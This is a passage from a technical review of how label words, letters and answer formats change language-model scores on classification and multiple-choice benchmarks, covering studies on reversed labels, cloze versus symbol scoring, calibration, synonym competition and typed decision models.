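Earlier work had already found large differences between models. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, used nine two-class datasets with 100 items each and stated the mapping in every prompt. Switching among natural mappings, such as "positive"/"negative", "1"/"0" and "yes"/"no", barely changed the scores of GPT-4 and the other strong models of the time. Unrelated words, such as "foo"/"bar" or "lake"/"river", lowered the scores of small models but had almost no effect on the strongest ones.

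Reversing the datasets' own label names had a much larger effect. Without examples, GPT-4 averaged 89.4% with the normal names and 58.4% with the reversed ones. Four examples raised the reversed score to 88.4%. ChatGPT gained far less from the same four examples, rising from 52.1% to 56.4%.

The results behind those averages varied widely by task. Reversing the names lowered GPT-4's accuracy by five points on SST-2, a sentiment task, and by 99 points on SICK, where the choice was between "entailment" and "contradiction". Accuracy on SICK therefore fell from at least 99% to at most 1%. Random answers would have scored about 50%, so GPT-4 must still have been distinguishing the two classes almost perfectly. It gave the conventional word almost every time, and these answers were marked wrong because the names were reversed.

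Asking the models to reason step by step helped on the inference tasks, much as solving the problem first helped GPT-3.5 with arithmetic. Even so, GPT-4 still averaged 24.3 points lower with reversed names than with normal names.

In *Logit Separability-Driven Samples and Multiple Class-Related Words Selection*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024) replaced each class's single label word in the examples with several related words. With one example per class on SST-2, this raised GPT2-xl's accuracy with an ordinary prompt from 71.74% to 85.63%, but LLaMA2-7b's only from 93.06% to 93.74%.

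The effect also varied between tasks. Using examples chosen by their own method, Zhu and colleagues found that the additional words improved LLaMA2-7b by 9.5 points on AMAN, an emotion task, and by 0.2 on IMDB. They chose the words with the help of a large labelled validation set, so this was not a strict few-shot comparison. GPT2-xl and LLaMA2-7b are also weak by current standards, so the sizes of these gains are weak evidence of how much newer models would gain.

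### Are badly specified prompts to blame?

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that the prompt sensitivity researchers measure often comes from flaws in their own prompts. Many studies use *underspecified* prompts, which leave out the task and the allowed answers. One example is a film review followed by "All in all, the film was". A better-specified prompt includes an instruction to classify the sentiment as either "negative" or "positive".

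Researchers wrote or collected ten underspecified prompts and ten prompts with instructions for seven datasets, then ran them on the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models. On the multiple-choice datasets, accuracy typically varied by 20–30% across the underspecified prompts and by only 2–3% across the prompts with instructions. The instructions raised average accuracy by just 3%, so their main effect was to make the results more consistent.

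The low probabilities of the label words help to explain this. With underspecified prompts, one Llama model assigned the label words probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹. A readout that compares only those words still returns a class, but it is ranking words the model would almost never generate.

Instructions solved only part of the problem, and on AG News they lowered accuracy for the base version of every model. Adding two worked examples per class was the most consistent remedy, especially in models trained to follow instructions.

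Pecher and colleagues rewrote whole prompts but kept the same label words in the sentiment and topic tasks. They acknowledge that they did not test changes to individual words. Their 20–30% figure therefore measures how much the template matters, and the effect of the labels may be larger or smaller.

Some of the experiments that did change the words support their argument. When Li and colleagues stated the mapping in the prompt, strong models performed about as well with one natural mapping as with another. In the two-class test on illicit promotion, adding examples removed most of the difference between labels. The large gains were for GPT2-xl, an old model that had little guidance beyond one example per class.

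The effect of reversed mappings is harder to explain by missing task information. The RTE prompt described the task, the format and the meaning of each symbol, yet reversing Y and N still lowered accuracy by 41 points. GPT-4 failed on SICK even though its instructions included the reversed mapping. The arithmetic experiment is a mixed case. Both versions of the prompt named the two permitted answers, and the instruction that closed the gap only told the model to work through the problem first, without explaining what the answers meant.

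The objection is therefore strongest in the ordinary case, where someone chooses between two sensible pairs of label words for a known task. A clear prompt and a few examples will often shrink the effect of that choice to a few points, but they don't always remove it. The RTE prompt was fully specified, and the choice between Y/N and A/B still moved the score by 5.8 points.

The remedy is not directly available when the task is unknown. An instruction such as "decide whether the review is negative or positive" reveals the task and its permitted answers, so the evaluator can't write it without first working out which task the input came from. A general instruction listing the labels of all fifteen tasks in the usual order would still leave it unclear what a shared word such as "true" means for a given input.

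Worked examples raise the same difficulty, because somebody has to choose them from the right task. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that three models scored between 78% and 92% on a four-class test with balanced examples. When all eight examples had the same label, accuracy on items from another class fell to 0%, and the models put more than 83% of the probability on the label in the examples. With random labels, accuracy fell only to between 45% and 73%, presumably because all the permitted words still appeared in the prompt.

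Those models were working on one known task. If examples from a different task have the same effect, a system that retrieves BoolQ examples for a COPA item will tend to answer "true" or "false", even if it could have worked out the cause or effect. A list of permitted answers is not always enough after training on several tasks. Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned LLaMA 2 model scored below chance on sentiment even with such a list.

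## What happens when labels become letters, numbers or choice indices?

A letter can work well as a label word. In the RTE experiment, Llama 3.3 did best with "A" and "B" before fine-tuning, but there "A" meant "entailment" in every item. In a multiple-choice benchmark, "A" means whichever option is listed first, so its meaning changes from one question to the next. The same is true of "choice1" in COPA.

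### One question in two formats

In the *symbol format*, the prompt lists all the options with a letter or number beside each, and the model picks a symbol. In the *cloze format*, the prompt contains only the question, and the program scores the text of each option as a continuation. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, illustrate both with a school science question that runs roughly as follows:

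| | Symbol format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What is Earth's core mostly made of? A. basalt B. iron C. magma D. quartz. Answer: | What is Earth's core mostly made of? Answer: |
| Strings the program compares | A, B, C, D | basalt, iron, magma, quartz |
| Correct string | B | iron |

Call the question q, the options o₁ to oₙ and their symbols s₁ to sₙ. The two readouts are then:

Symbol: choose the i with the highest log P(sᵢ | q, s₁ o₁, …, sₙ oₙ)

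Cloze: choose the i with the highest log P(oᵢ | q), usually after a correction for length

In the cloze format, the model never sees the other options, so their order can't affect the result (*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, 2026). For the same reason, the format can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above". The symbol format avoids the length correction because each symbol is normally one token. However, most models treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before each letter in the list, so that it matches the token the model has to produce.

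The cloze format also removes the need to choose label words, since the text of each option serves as its label, but someone still has to choose the template and the length correction.

### Deciding on an answer and finding its letter

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses a prompt that states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists "yellow" as option A. Even here, the model must work out that the answer is "yellow" and then connect "yellow" to "A". The second step is called *symbol binding*.

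*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) introduced the idea and a way to measure it. A question with n options can be presented in n! orders, or 24 for four options. A model that binds well should pick the same option text in every order, even if that text is wrong. The measure is the share of orders in which the model picks the text it chooses most often. A model that picks "iron" in 18 of the 24 orders scores 75%. A model that always answers "A" scores 25%, because each option comes first in six of the orders. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised this score consistently across the models tested.

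Some evidence suggests that the two steps happen at different points inside a model. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to identify the winning option from the internal activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B at several points in the prompt. The probes could already do this just after the last option, before the prompt had asked for an answer.

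Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters but left the texts in order. At that early point, the probes could still predict the position of the chosen text but not the letter the model would produce. Near the "Answer:" cue, they could predict the letter but not the position. The models seem to choose a text first and look up its letter later. Edits to the activations also supported this interpretation, although the models are small and a probe can find information that a model doesn't use.

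Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a wrong decision from a right decision that the model mapped to the wrong letter.

### When letters help and when they hurt

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the formats on eight benchmarks, using 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families with up to 24 billion parameters. They corrected the cloze scores by dividing by the number of tokens. These are the averages without worked examples:

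| Benchmark | Symbol | Cloze | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 89.1% | 62.6% | +26.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 77.8% | 41.5% | +36.3 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 63.6% | 40.1% | +23.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 73.5% | 43.9% | +29.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 69.4% | 39.7% | +29.7 |
| HellaSwag (how does this scene continue?) | 34.4% | 70.8% | −36.4 |
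| PIQA (how do you do this household task?) | 60.3% | 78.0% | −17.8 |
| WinoGrande (which noun fills the blank?) | 58.1% | 65.6% | −7.5 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the type of task. The symbol format suits questions such as "Which of the following…" because they make sense only when the options are visible. The cloze format suits HellaSwag because the task is to find the natural continuation of a text, which is what language models learn to predict in training.

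That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the worked examples changed the picture a good deal. Lee and colleagues also tested 1, 2, 5 and 10 examples, averaging over five random selections. A few of their results show how much the models differed:

| Model and benchmark | Symbol, no examples | Symbol, ten | Cloze, no examples | Cloze, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, HellaSwag | 29.2% | 85.5% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
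| Llama-3.1-8B, HellaSwag | 25.2% | 53.8% | 78.5% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HellaSwag | 25.1% | 25.7% | 62.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, ARC-Challenge | 92.5% | 92.9% | 41.0% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ARC-Challenge | 44.3% | 32.5% | 35.5% | 38.2% |

Ten examples usually narrowed the gap without closing it, as Lee and colleagues conclude. On HellaSwag, however, the number of models that did better with letters than with cloze scoring rose from one of 22 without examples to eight with ten examples, seven of them Qwen models. On ARC-Challenge, the smallest Llama model became less accurate with letters when given examples.

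Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 29.2% to 84.5% with one example in the prompt. One example can hardly have taught the model which scenes are plausible, so it probably showed the model what kind of answer to give. Lee and colleagues' prompt contains an unfinished scene, four lettered endings and the word "Completion:", with no instruction to choose a letter. Gu and colleagues add "Choose the best continuation:" for the same benchmark. Some of the 36-point gap may therefore come from an underspecified prompt, a problem Pecher and colleagues found in sentiment and topic tasks.

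Cloze scores also depend on a hand-chosen length correction. Gu and colleagues tested four corrections on 15 models, and subtracting an option's log-probability without the question gave every model its best result on OpenBookQA. Lee and colleagues divided by the number of tokens instead, so their cloze scores on that benchmark are probably lower than they could be.

### Can a program choose the format for each question?

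Lee and colleagues then trained a classifier that assigns each question to one format, which the language model uses to answer it. They built the classifier on DeBERTaV3, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it, and trained it on two kinds of labels.

For the first kind, people applied grammatical rules to 200 questions per benchmark, choosing the cloze format when an option would complete the question as a sentence. Choosing formats this way lowered accuracy on most benchmarks compared with using the better single format throughout. The average drop on OpenBookQA was 17.0 points.

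For the second kind, the language model answered the training questions in both formats. If it was right in only one, that format became the label, provided the model also gave the correct answer a higher probability in that format. If it was right in both, the label was the format in which the correct answer had a clearly larger lead over the second-best option. Questions it got wrong in both were left out. This version raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA, changed it by less than a point on most of the other benchmarks, and lowered it by 1.2 on MMLU.

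These gains may be unreliable because one of the classifier's inputs is unclear. Lee and colleagues list the inputs as the question, the options and "the index of the answer", but they don't say whether this is the correct answer or where it would come from at test time. It is unlikely to be the language model's own answer, because the model answers only after the classifier has chosen a format.

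The scores themselves offer a check. Suppose the symbol format gets a share p of the questions right, the cloze format gets a share r right, and the two are independent. At least one format is then right on this share of questions:

p + (1 − p) · r

No choice between the formats can do better than that. The reported results come remarkably close to it:

| Model and benchmark | Symbol | Cloze | Best possible if independent | With the classifier |
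|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, HellaSwag | 25.1% | 62.7% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, PIQA | 49.1% | 76.7% | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HellaSwag | 25.2% | 78.5% | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIQA | 51.6% | 81.2% | 90.9% | 91.0% |

In all four cases, the letters were right about as often as guesses. If the classifier had no information about the correct answers, the language model should have correctly answered only about a quarter or half of the questions moved to the symbol format, and accuracy should have fallen. Near-perfect selection makes sense if the model almost always gives the same letter, say "A", and the classifier moves exactly those questions whose correct answer is A to the symbol format.

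The classifier could do this in two ways. It may have received the correct index at test time, which would mean that the answers leaked and the method can't work on questions whose answers are unknown. Or it may have learned to solve the questions itself, since it trained on questions from the same benchmarks, including nearly 32,000 from HellaSwag. In either case, the gains are weak evidence of hidden abilities in the language model. Running the classifier again without the index would show which explanation is right. The comparison of the formats themselves doesn't depend on the classifier, so this problem doesn't affect it.

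### Finding the texts that belong to a class

An index can also stand for an input instead of an answer. In *Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025) put several numbered texts into one prompt. They used six classification benchmarks, including SST-2, AG News and WiC, and seven models, from Vicuna 13B to GPT-4. In one task, the model wrote a class for each text. In the two selection tasks, it listed the numbers of the texts in each class, either for all classes in one prompt or for one class per prompt.

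All three tasks require the same classifications. The models averaged 72.3% when they wrote the classes, close to their 75.5% when they saw one text at a time. Listing the numbers for all classes together lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, and listing them one class at a time lowered it by 32.0 points. The drops appeared even with only three or five texts.

When Wang, Kodner and Rambow replaced each AG News text with its correct class name, so the models no longer had to classify, the three strongest models selected the right numbers almost every time. The models had trouble when they had to classify and select at once. Telling them to write out the classes first, with one worked example, helped surprisingly little. With ten texts per prompt, it raised the score for selecting one class at a time from 45.5% to 48.6%, still far below the 74.3% for writing classes.

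The 32-point drop partly reflects a stricter test. With one prompt per class, a text counts as correct only if the model includes it in the right list and leaves it out of all the others. If a model made each of four decisions correctly 90% of the time, and independently, it would get all four right 66% of the time. The 12.1-point drop is a fairer estimate of how much the indices hurt performance, although on CoLA with two worked examples, the models did better when they listed numbers for all classes than when they wrote the classes. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the drops may be smaller now.

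### Does it matter which symbols the list uses?

If letters add a step, one remedy is to remove them. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) put the same dash before every option and asked the model to write out the full text of its answer. A second, small model then matched that text to the most similar option. They compared this method with ordinary lettered options on 13 models, with five worked examples in the prompt.

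Nowak and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 questions made of random words, each with a randomly chosen "correct" answer. When the options were labelled with letters and kept in their original order, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. The researchers then moved the correct answer to the same position in every question, including the worked examples. Some models scored above 95% because they copied the pattern in the examples. When dashes replaced the letters and the models had to answer with the full text of an option, eight of the 13 models still averaged about 25% after the move.

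That comparison changes both the symbols and the form of the answer, so Nowak and colleagues also tested each change separately. Full-text answers reduced the copying more than dashes did. Some models still scored well above chance when the options had dashes but the answer was a letter, so the distinct symbols are only part of the problem.

Researchers measured how much accuracy varied on five real benchmarks as the correct answer moved, then divided the variance with dashes and full text by the variance with letters. The average ratio was 0.33, a threefold reduction. On four of the benchmarks, the correct answer moved in the examples too, which rewards copying and makes accuracy look less stable than it would be in an ordinary test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, only the test questions changed, and the ratio was 0.49. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question,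 the ratio was 0.99, so the new format made no difference on average.

When all answers were given as full text, marking every choice with the same symbol gave steadier results than using distinct markers such as letters, numbers or different emoji. Nowak and colleagues suspect that "X" is a poor marker because people often use it to indicate a wrong answer, which would make it a label word with an unwanted meaning.

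Individual answers can still change when accuracy becomes steadier. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, tracked individual answers across 41 model versions and 60 reasoning questions. They moved each label along by one place, left the option texts where they were, and checked whether the model still chose the same text. They also repeated the original prompt exactly, because a model can change its answer for no visible reason.

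GPT-4o got 39 of the 50 objectively scored questions right both before and after the relabelling, but 11 of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong option to another. The exact repeat changed four answers. Satla and Nagaraj picked this case afterwards because it clearly shows gains and losses cancelling out, but the wider results were similar. In a group of ten model versions, relabelling changed 95 of 498 answers, compared with 26 for the repeat. Of those 95, 26 went from right to wrong and 31 from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by only one point.

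Relabelling hardly changed some models' answers. Across all 60 questions, it changed 6.7 more answers per 100 than repetition did in one group of 18 versions, 11.8 more in the group of ten, and 0.7 more in a group of 13. The groups differ in both models and settings, so it is unclear from this study which explains the difference.

Satla and Nagaraj also tested labels when no answer was better than another. Asked to choose freely among ZK, MP, RV and QT, one Cohere model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, while Grok 3 chose whichever label was listed first all 50 times. Such preferences were common, but they hardly predicted how many answers a model would change on the reasoning questions (the correlation was 0.04, though this is very uncertain with only 17 versions).

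### Reporting the better of two scores

Gu and colleagues designed OLMES to compare models that can use letters with smaller ones that can't. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models, explains that OLMES runs each model in both formats and keeps the higher score. Every prompt contains the same five hand-picked examples, with the correct answers spread evenly across the letters, which removes the pattern that the models copied in the random-word test.

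OLMES counts the higher of a model's letter and cloze scores, which can make a large difference. Earlier reports had put Mistral-7B between 54.9% and 60.0% on ARC-Challenge, but under OLMES it scored 78.6% with letters. Llama2-7B scored 54.2% with the cloze format. The comparison is fair for measuring how much science each model can show in its better format. It is less useful to someone whose system has to answer with a letter, because a model that fails at symbol binding can still get a good score. Taking the higher of two scores on the same test questions also slightly favours lucky results.

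A system that receives inputs from unknown tasks can't simply apply this rule, because the better format depends on the benchmark and finding it takes questions with known answers. The cloze format does have the advantage of working without the benchmark's labels. A COPA item includes its two candidate sentences, so a program that recognises it as a multiple-choice question can score them directly, whether the benchmark labels the first one "choice1", "A" or "false".

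## Why do label words have this effect?

Most experiments that change label words measure how much the score changes, but not why. At least three separate problems can cause the change, and fixing one may not help with another or may make it worse.

### Some words start with a higher probability

Some words are more common than others in the text a model learned from. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on DBpedia, although the dataset's 14 classes are equally frequent. Across the classes, the more common a label word was in general text, the more often GPT-3 tended to predict it (correlation 0.67).

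Zhao and colleagues measured this kind of preference by replacing the input with "N/A" and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. With two worked examples of sentiment, GPT-3 scored "N/A" as 61.8% positive, where an unbiased model would give 50%. Their correction, *contextual calibration*, divides the preference out:

q = softmax(Wp + b), where W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

Here p holds the label words' probabilities for a real input, rescaled to add up to one, and p_cf holds the same probabilities for the content-free input. The softmax doesn't change which class comes first, so the prediction is the class with the highest ratio of p to p_cf. The review in this example is invented:

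| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probability for a review | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Ratio | 0.97 | 1.05 |

Calibration changes the prediction from positive to negative, in effect by moving the cut-off for a positive answer from 0.5 to 0.618. On one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that the best cut-off was 0.68, which gave 94% accuracy. The model had ranked the reviews well, but a cut-off of 0.5 was too low.

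The rest of the prompt also contributes to the preference. When three positive examples came before one negative example, a small version of GPT-3 answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. Calibration therefore has to be repeated for each prompt.

The topic of the inputs can also favour a label word. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, call this *domain-label bias*. They gave the model GPT-J random English words in place of a tweet, and it showed no preference between "neutral" and "hate". With random words taken from a hate-speech dataset, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. The words were in no sensible order, so there was no message to classify. Fei and colleagues measure the bias as half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

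bias = ½ Σ_y |P(y | random English words) − P(y | random words from the task)|

If the English words give exactly 0.5 for each class, the bias here is ½(0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45.

An "N/A" input can't reveal this bias because it contains none of the task's vocabulary. Fei and colleagues instead average the model's label probabilities over 20 random texts made from the task's own words, then divide the probabilities for each test input by that average. On three tweet datasets with strong bias, GPT-J with eight examples had an average macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes, here out of 100) of 50.8 without correction, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with the new method. Doubling the number of examples raised the uncorrected score only to 53.7.

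Both corrections can fail when a task compares two texts. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a prompt in which "N/A" replaces both the question and the answer. Because the two strings match, the model leans towards "entailment", so the supposedly empty input adds its own bias. Using random words from the task instead also failed on this dataset.

Not knowing the task would make the correction even harder, because random words from a mixed stream of tweets, reviews and reading questions would reflect all of those tasks at once.

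### Synonyms share the probability

In the earlier invented example, "false" had a probability of 0.05 and "true" had 0.02, while "yes" had 0.20 and "no" had 0.10. But "yes" and "true" may express the same decision, as may "no" and "false". Adding each pair together gives 0.22 for the positive class and 0.15 for the negative class, so the prediction changes from false to true.

Holtzman, West and colleagues named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't on the list. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so the model can choose "puddle" instead.

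Their remedy is a version of the usual correction for an option's probability without the question. It chooses the option y with the highest value of

P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain)

where x is the full question and x_domain is a short stub such as "because". Like contextual calibration, this also corrects for words that are common to begin with, so a gain in accuracy can't show which of the two problems it solved.

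Holtzman and colleagues ran a better test on COPA. In the original format, the model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". They reversed the order, so the model scored "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored continuation was the same both times, so different wordings could no longer compete for probability.

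| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Original, raw probability | Original, with the ratio | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 68.4% | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| 6.7 billion | 75.8% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| 13 billion | 79.2% | 84.2% | 79.0% |
| 175 billion | 85.2% | 89.2% | 83.6% |

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition between wordings is the main reason raw probabilities do badly. The GPT-3 results hardly support this. Reversing the sentences to remove the competition changed accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.0 points, while the ratio raised it by as much as 6.0. The reversed sentences are less natural, as Holtzman and colleagues point out, and this may have hidden a gain. Still, much of the ratio's benefit could come from correcting for common phrases.

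Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when synonyms can matter at all. Add up the probabilities of the listed options and call the total M. Whatever is left, 1 − M, is the most that synonyms could hold. They can't change the prediction if

1 − M < P(first choice) − P(second choice)

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 to "puddle". Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", adding it would raise the total for "puddle" to only 0.45. In the true/false example, the remaining probability is 0.93 and the leading label is ahead by only 0.03, so counting synonyms could easily change the result.

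Listing the answer options in the prompt and adding a worked example moved most of the probability onto those options. With just two examples, synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' predictions. But accuracy didn't always rise with the total probability on the options. On MMLU, the rank correlation between them was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, but −0.84 for both OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, which did best when they saw only the question.

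Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that a bare question is closest to the text prediction these models were trained for. The prompts with the highest M also asked for a letter, so weak symbol binding may have contributed. Either way, M measures how well a model keeps to the listed options, and it can do that while choosing the wrong one. All three datasets had different options for every question, and Wiegreffe and colleagues note that fixed label words might behave differently.

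More recent evidence does come from fixed label words. In *The Silent Vote*, Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) added the scores of related words to each label's score for Qwen-3 and Phi-4-mini. On datasets of emotions and online comments, this improved macro-F1 and the match between the models' confidence and their accuracy. Rescaling the label words' scores alone had made the models overconfident.

### A name can override its definition

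The everyday meaning of a label word can also conflict with the meaning that the task gives it. *Typed decision models* can be used to test this separately. These are small models that return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. The first, Jev, came out in September 2026 for jobs such as routing support tickets, and open versions soon followed. The caller supplies an input, a question and a set of options, each with a short name and a definition. An option named "billing", for example, might be defined as "invoices, payments and refunds". The definition is supposed to determine what the option means, and the name should only identify the answer.

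Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, tested whether the models work this way. In one task, "no" normally goes with "No human attention is warranted" and "yes" with "A human should inspect this run". Sun and colleagues swapped the names, stated the new pairing in the input and left everything else alone. A model that follows the definitions should choose the same definition as before and return the other name. The table shows how often each model switched to the other definition instead:

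| Names | Laya | Open-Jev | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 76.9% | 19.5% | 32.5% |
| false/true | 49.7% | 47.8% | 31.9% |
| 0/1 | 6.5% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| A/B | 6.0% | 26.0% | 1.7% |

For Laya and Jev, swapping neutral names had little effect, so the swap itself isn't the problem. Random strings such as "xg6a6" also gave low switch rates, 6.9% for Laya and 2.0% for Jev. The results for Open-Jev are less clear. It switched more often with A and B than with "yes" and "no", and its accuracy was only about 60% before any swap.

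Competition from synonyms can't explain these results, because the models divide all the probability among the supplied options. A fixed preference for "yes" can't explain Laya's result either, because it would multiply the odds of "yes" by the same factor for every input and leave the ranking of the inputs unchanged. Sun and colleagues measured that ranking with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. With "yes" and "no" swapped, Laya's AUC fell from 93.8% to 23.2%, where 50% is chance. Much like GPT-4 with reversed names on SICK, Laya still separated the two kinds of input but mostly in the wrong direction, which changing the cut-off can't fix.

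Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, traced the effect to the way the software writes out the options. Laya's code turns each option into "name: definition". VON, another open model, receives only the definition, and its code uses the name afterwards to report the answer. Azizi and colleagues removed the names from Laya's input and added them to VON's, without changing any weights. These are the results on SST-2, RTE and CB combined:

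| Model | Usual names | A, B, … | Names of the wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 84.9% | 79.7% | 13.6% |
| Laya, names removed | 80.7% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| VON | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| VON, names added | 85.7% | 85.1% | 22.8% |

Removing the names from Laya's input was bound to eliminate their effect, since the input was then the same in all three conditions. Adding names to VON's input was more informative, because it made VON, which normally receives no names, follow a wrong name over a correct definition.

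The effect doesn't require the special output layer of typed decision models either. When Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary language model, scored the same options, its accuracy fell from 75.5% with the usual names to 20.7% with the wrong ones.

None of this explains why one short name outweighs a longer definition. Sun and colleagues suggest that the scoring method may matter, though they didn't test this. Open-Jev averages over all the option's tokens, so a long definition may dilute the name, while Laya takes its score from a marker placed at the option.

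### Why letters helped on one test and hurt on another

Replacing label names with letters, which might seem to be the remedy if names override definitions, helped on one dataset and hurt on another. On PolicyBench, a set of artificial support tickets that Azizi and colleagues built, letters raised Laya's accuracy from 74.2% to 89.3%. On Sun and colleagues' 683 questions with three to sixteen options, letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. Both teams used the same version of Laya, so the difference in results probably comes from the questions.

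| Test | Names and definitions | Letters and definitions | Names only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyBench | 74.2% | 89.3% | 56.9% | 52.8% |
| SST-2, RTE and CB | 84.9% | 79.7% | 85.6% | 56.9% |
| Three to sixteen options | 56.4% | 27.8% | not tested | not tested |

In PolicyBench, the options are "escalate" and "hold", and only the definition gives the rule, for instance that the customer is on the Enterprise plan and wants a refund. The names don't indicate which tickets qualify, and Laya did little better than guessing when it had only the names. On the ordinary classification tasks, the names were enough. Laya could use the definitions alone, but adding them to the names didn't help.

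This explains why names didn't help on PolicyBench, but not why they lowered accuracy. Part of the reason is a bias toward one name. With "escalate" and "hold", 63.4% of Laya's answers matched its answer to an empty ticket, compared with 52.4% with letters. Dividing each name's probability by its probability on an empty ticket, as in contextual calibration, raised accuracy by 3.9 points, about a quarter of the gain from switching to letters. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction raised accuracy by 7.5 points and letters raised it by 12.0, so this bias seems to explain more of that model's problem.

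The rest is harder to explain. Laya scored higher with the definitions of "escalate" and "hold" swapped (83.6%) than with the correct ones, but another version of Laya fell from 79.1% to 53.0% after the same swap. Azizi and colleagues suggest that the two words push different policies in different directions.

Accuracy may have dropped on the questions with more options for the opposite reason, because the names there were useful. One question asks what number a short program stores. One option has the name "0" and the definition "The exact integer result is 0", so the name contains the answer. Laya chose this option correctly, but when the name "0" was moved to the definition for −17, Laya chose that one instead. If most of the questions are like this, replacing the names with letters removed the part of each option that Laya relied on most. This is a conjecture, because Sun and colleagues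 didn't test names without definitions. Long lists of letters may also cause difficulties of their own. Sun and colleagues treat the result as only a rough indication, since accuracy was low even with the original names.

Ordinary language models also differ in how much they use definitions. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula et al., 2025) tested four models and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On e-SNLI, an inference task, adding expert definitions lowered GPT-4's score from 0.86 to 0.80 and Mistral-7B's from 0.57 to 0.32. On HateXplain, which separates hate speech from offensive and normal posts, definitions raised all four models' scores. The boundary between "hate speech" and "offensive" depends on the dataset's own rules, so the label names alone probably explain the task less fully than they do on e-SNLI.

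Mohammadi and colleagues also paired the label names with the wrong definitions. GPT-4's score on e-SNLI fell from 0.83 to an average of 0.74. They take such drops as evidence that models generally prioritize the definitions. But if they still scored answers by the original names, as their discussion implies, a model that fully followed the swapped definitions would have averaged about −0.17, because its answers would usually have had the wrong name. GPT-4's average of 0.74 suggests that it mostly kept to the names' usual meanings.

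### Where in the model the label word comes in

Label words could change a model's decision, or they could prevent the model from expressing the same decision. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, tried to separate making the decision from expressing it by copying activations from one run of a model into another.

Tao and colleagues ran a model twice and copied the activation at the last token from one layer of the first run into the same layer of the second. In the first run, the worked examples use "true" and "false", and the model is about to answer "true". In the second, the examples use "cat" for true and "dog" for false, and a different test item leads the model to answer "dog". If the copied activation contains a decision but not yet a word, the second run should produce "cat", its label for true.

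In Gemma-7B, copying the activation from the first 17 layers had little effect, and the model usually still answered "dog". Copying from layers 18 to 20, in the middle of the network, changed the answer to "cat" in at least 70% of cases in nearly all settings. Copying from later layers increasingly produced "true", so by then the activation already contained that word. The same pattern appeared in three other models, up to Llama-3.1-70B, and resembles what Wong and colleagues found for letters.

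Tao and colleagues tested whether the copied activation contained a decision or only a description of the test item, which the second run then classified for itself. They kept "true" and "false" as the labels in both runs but changed the task in the first, for example to telling government documents from fiction. Copying still transferred the first run's answer at similar layers, although less consistently. The second run had no instructions for that task, so the activation probably contained a decision.

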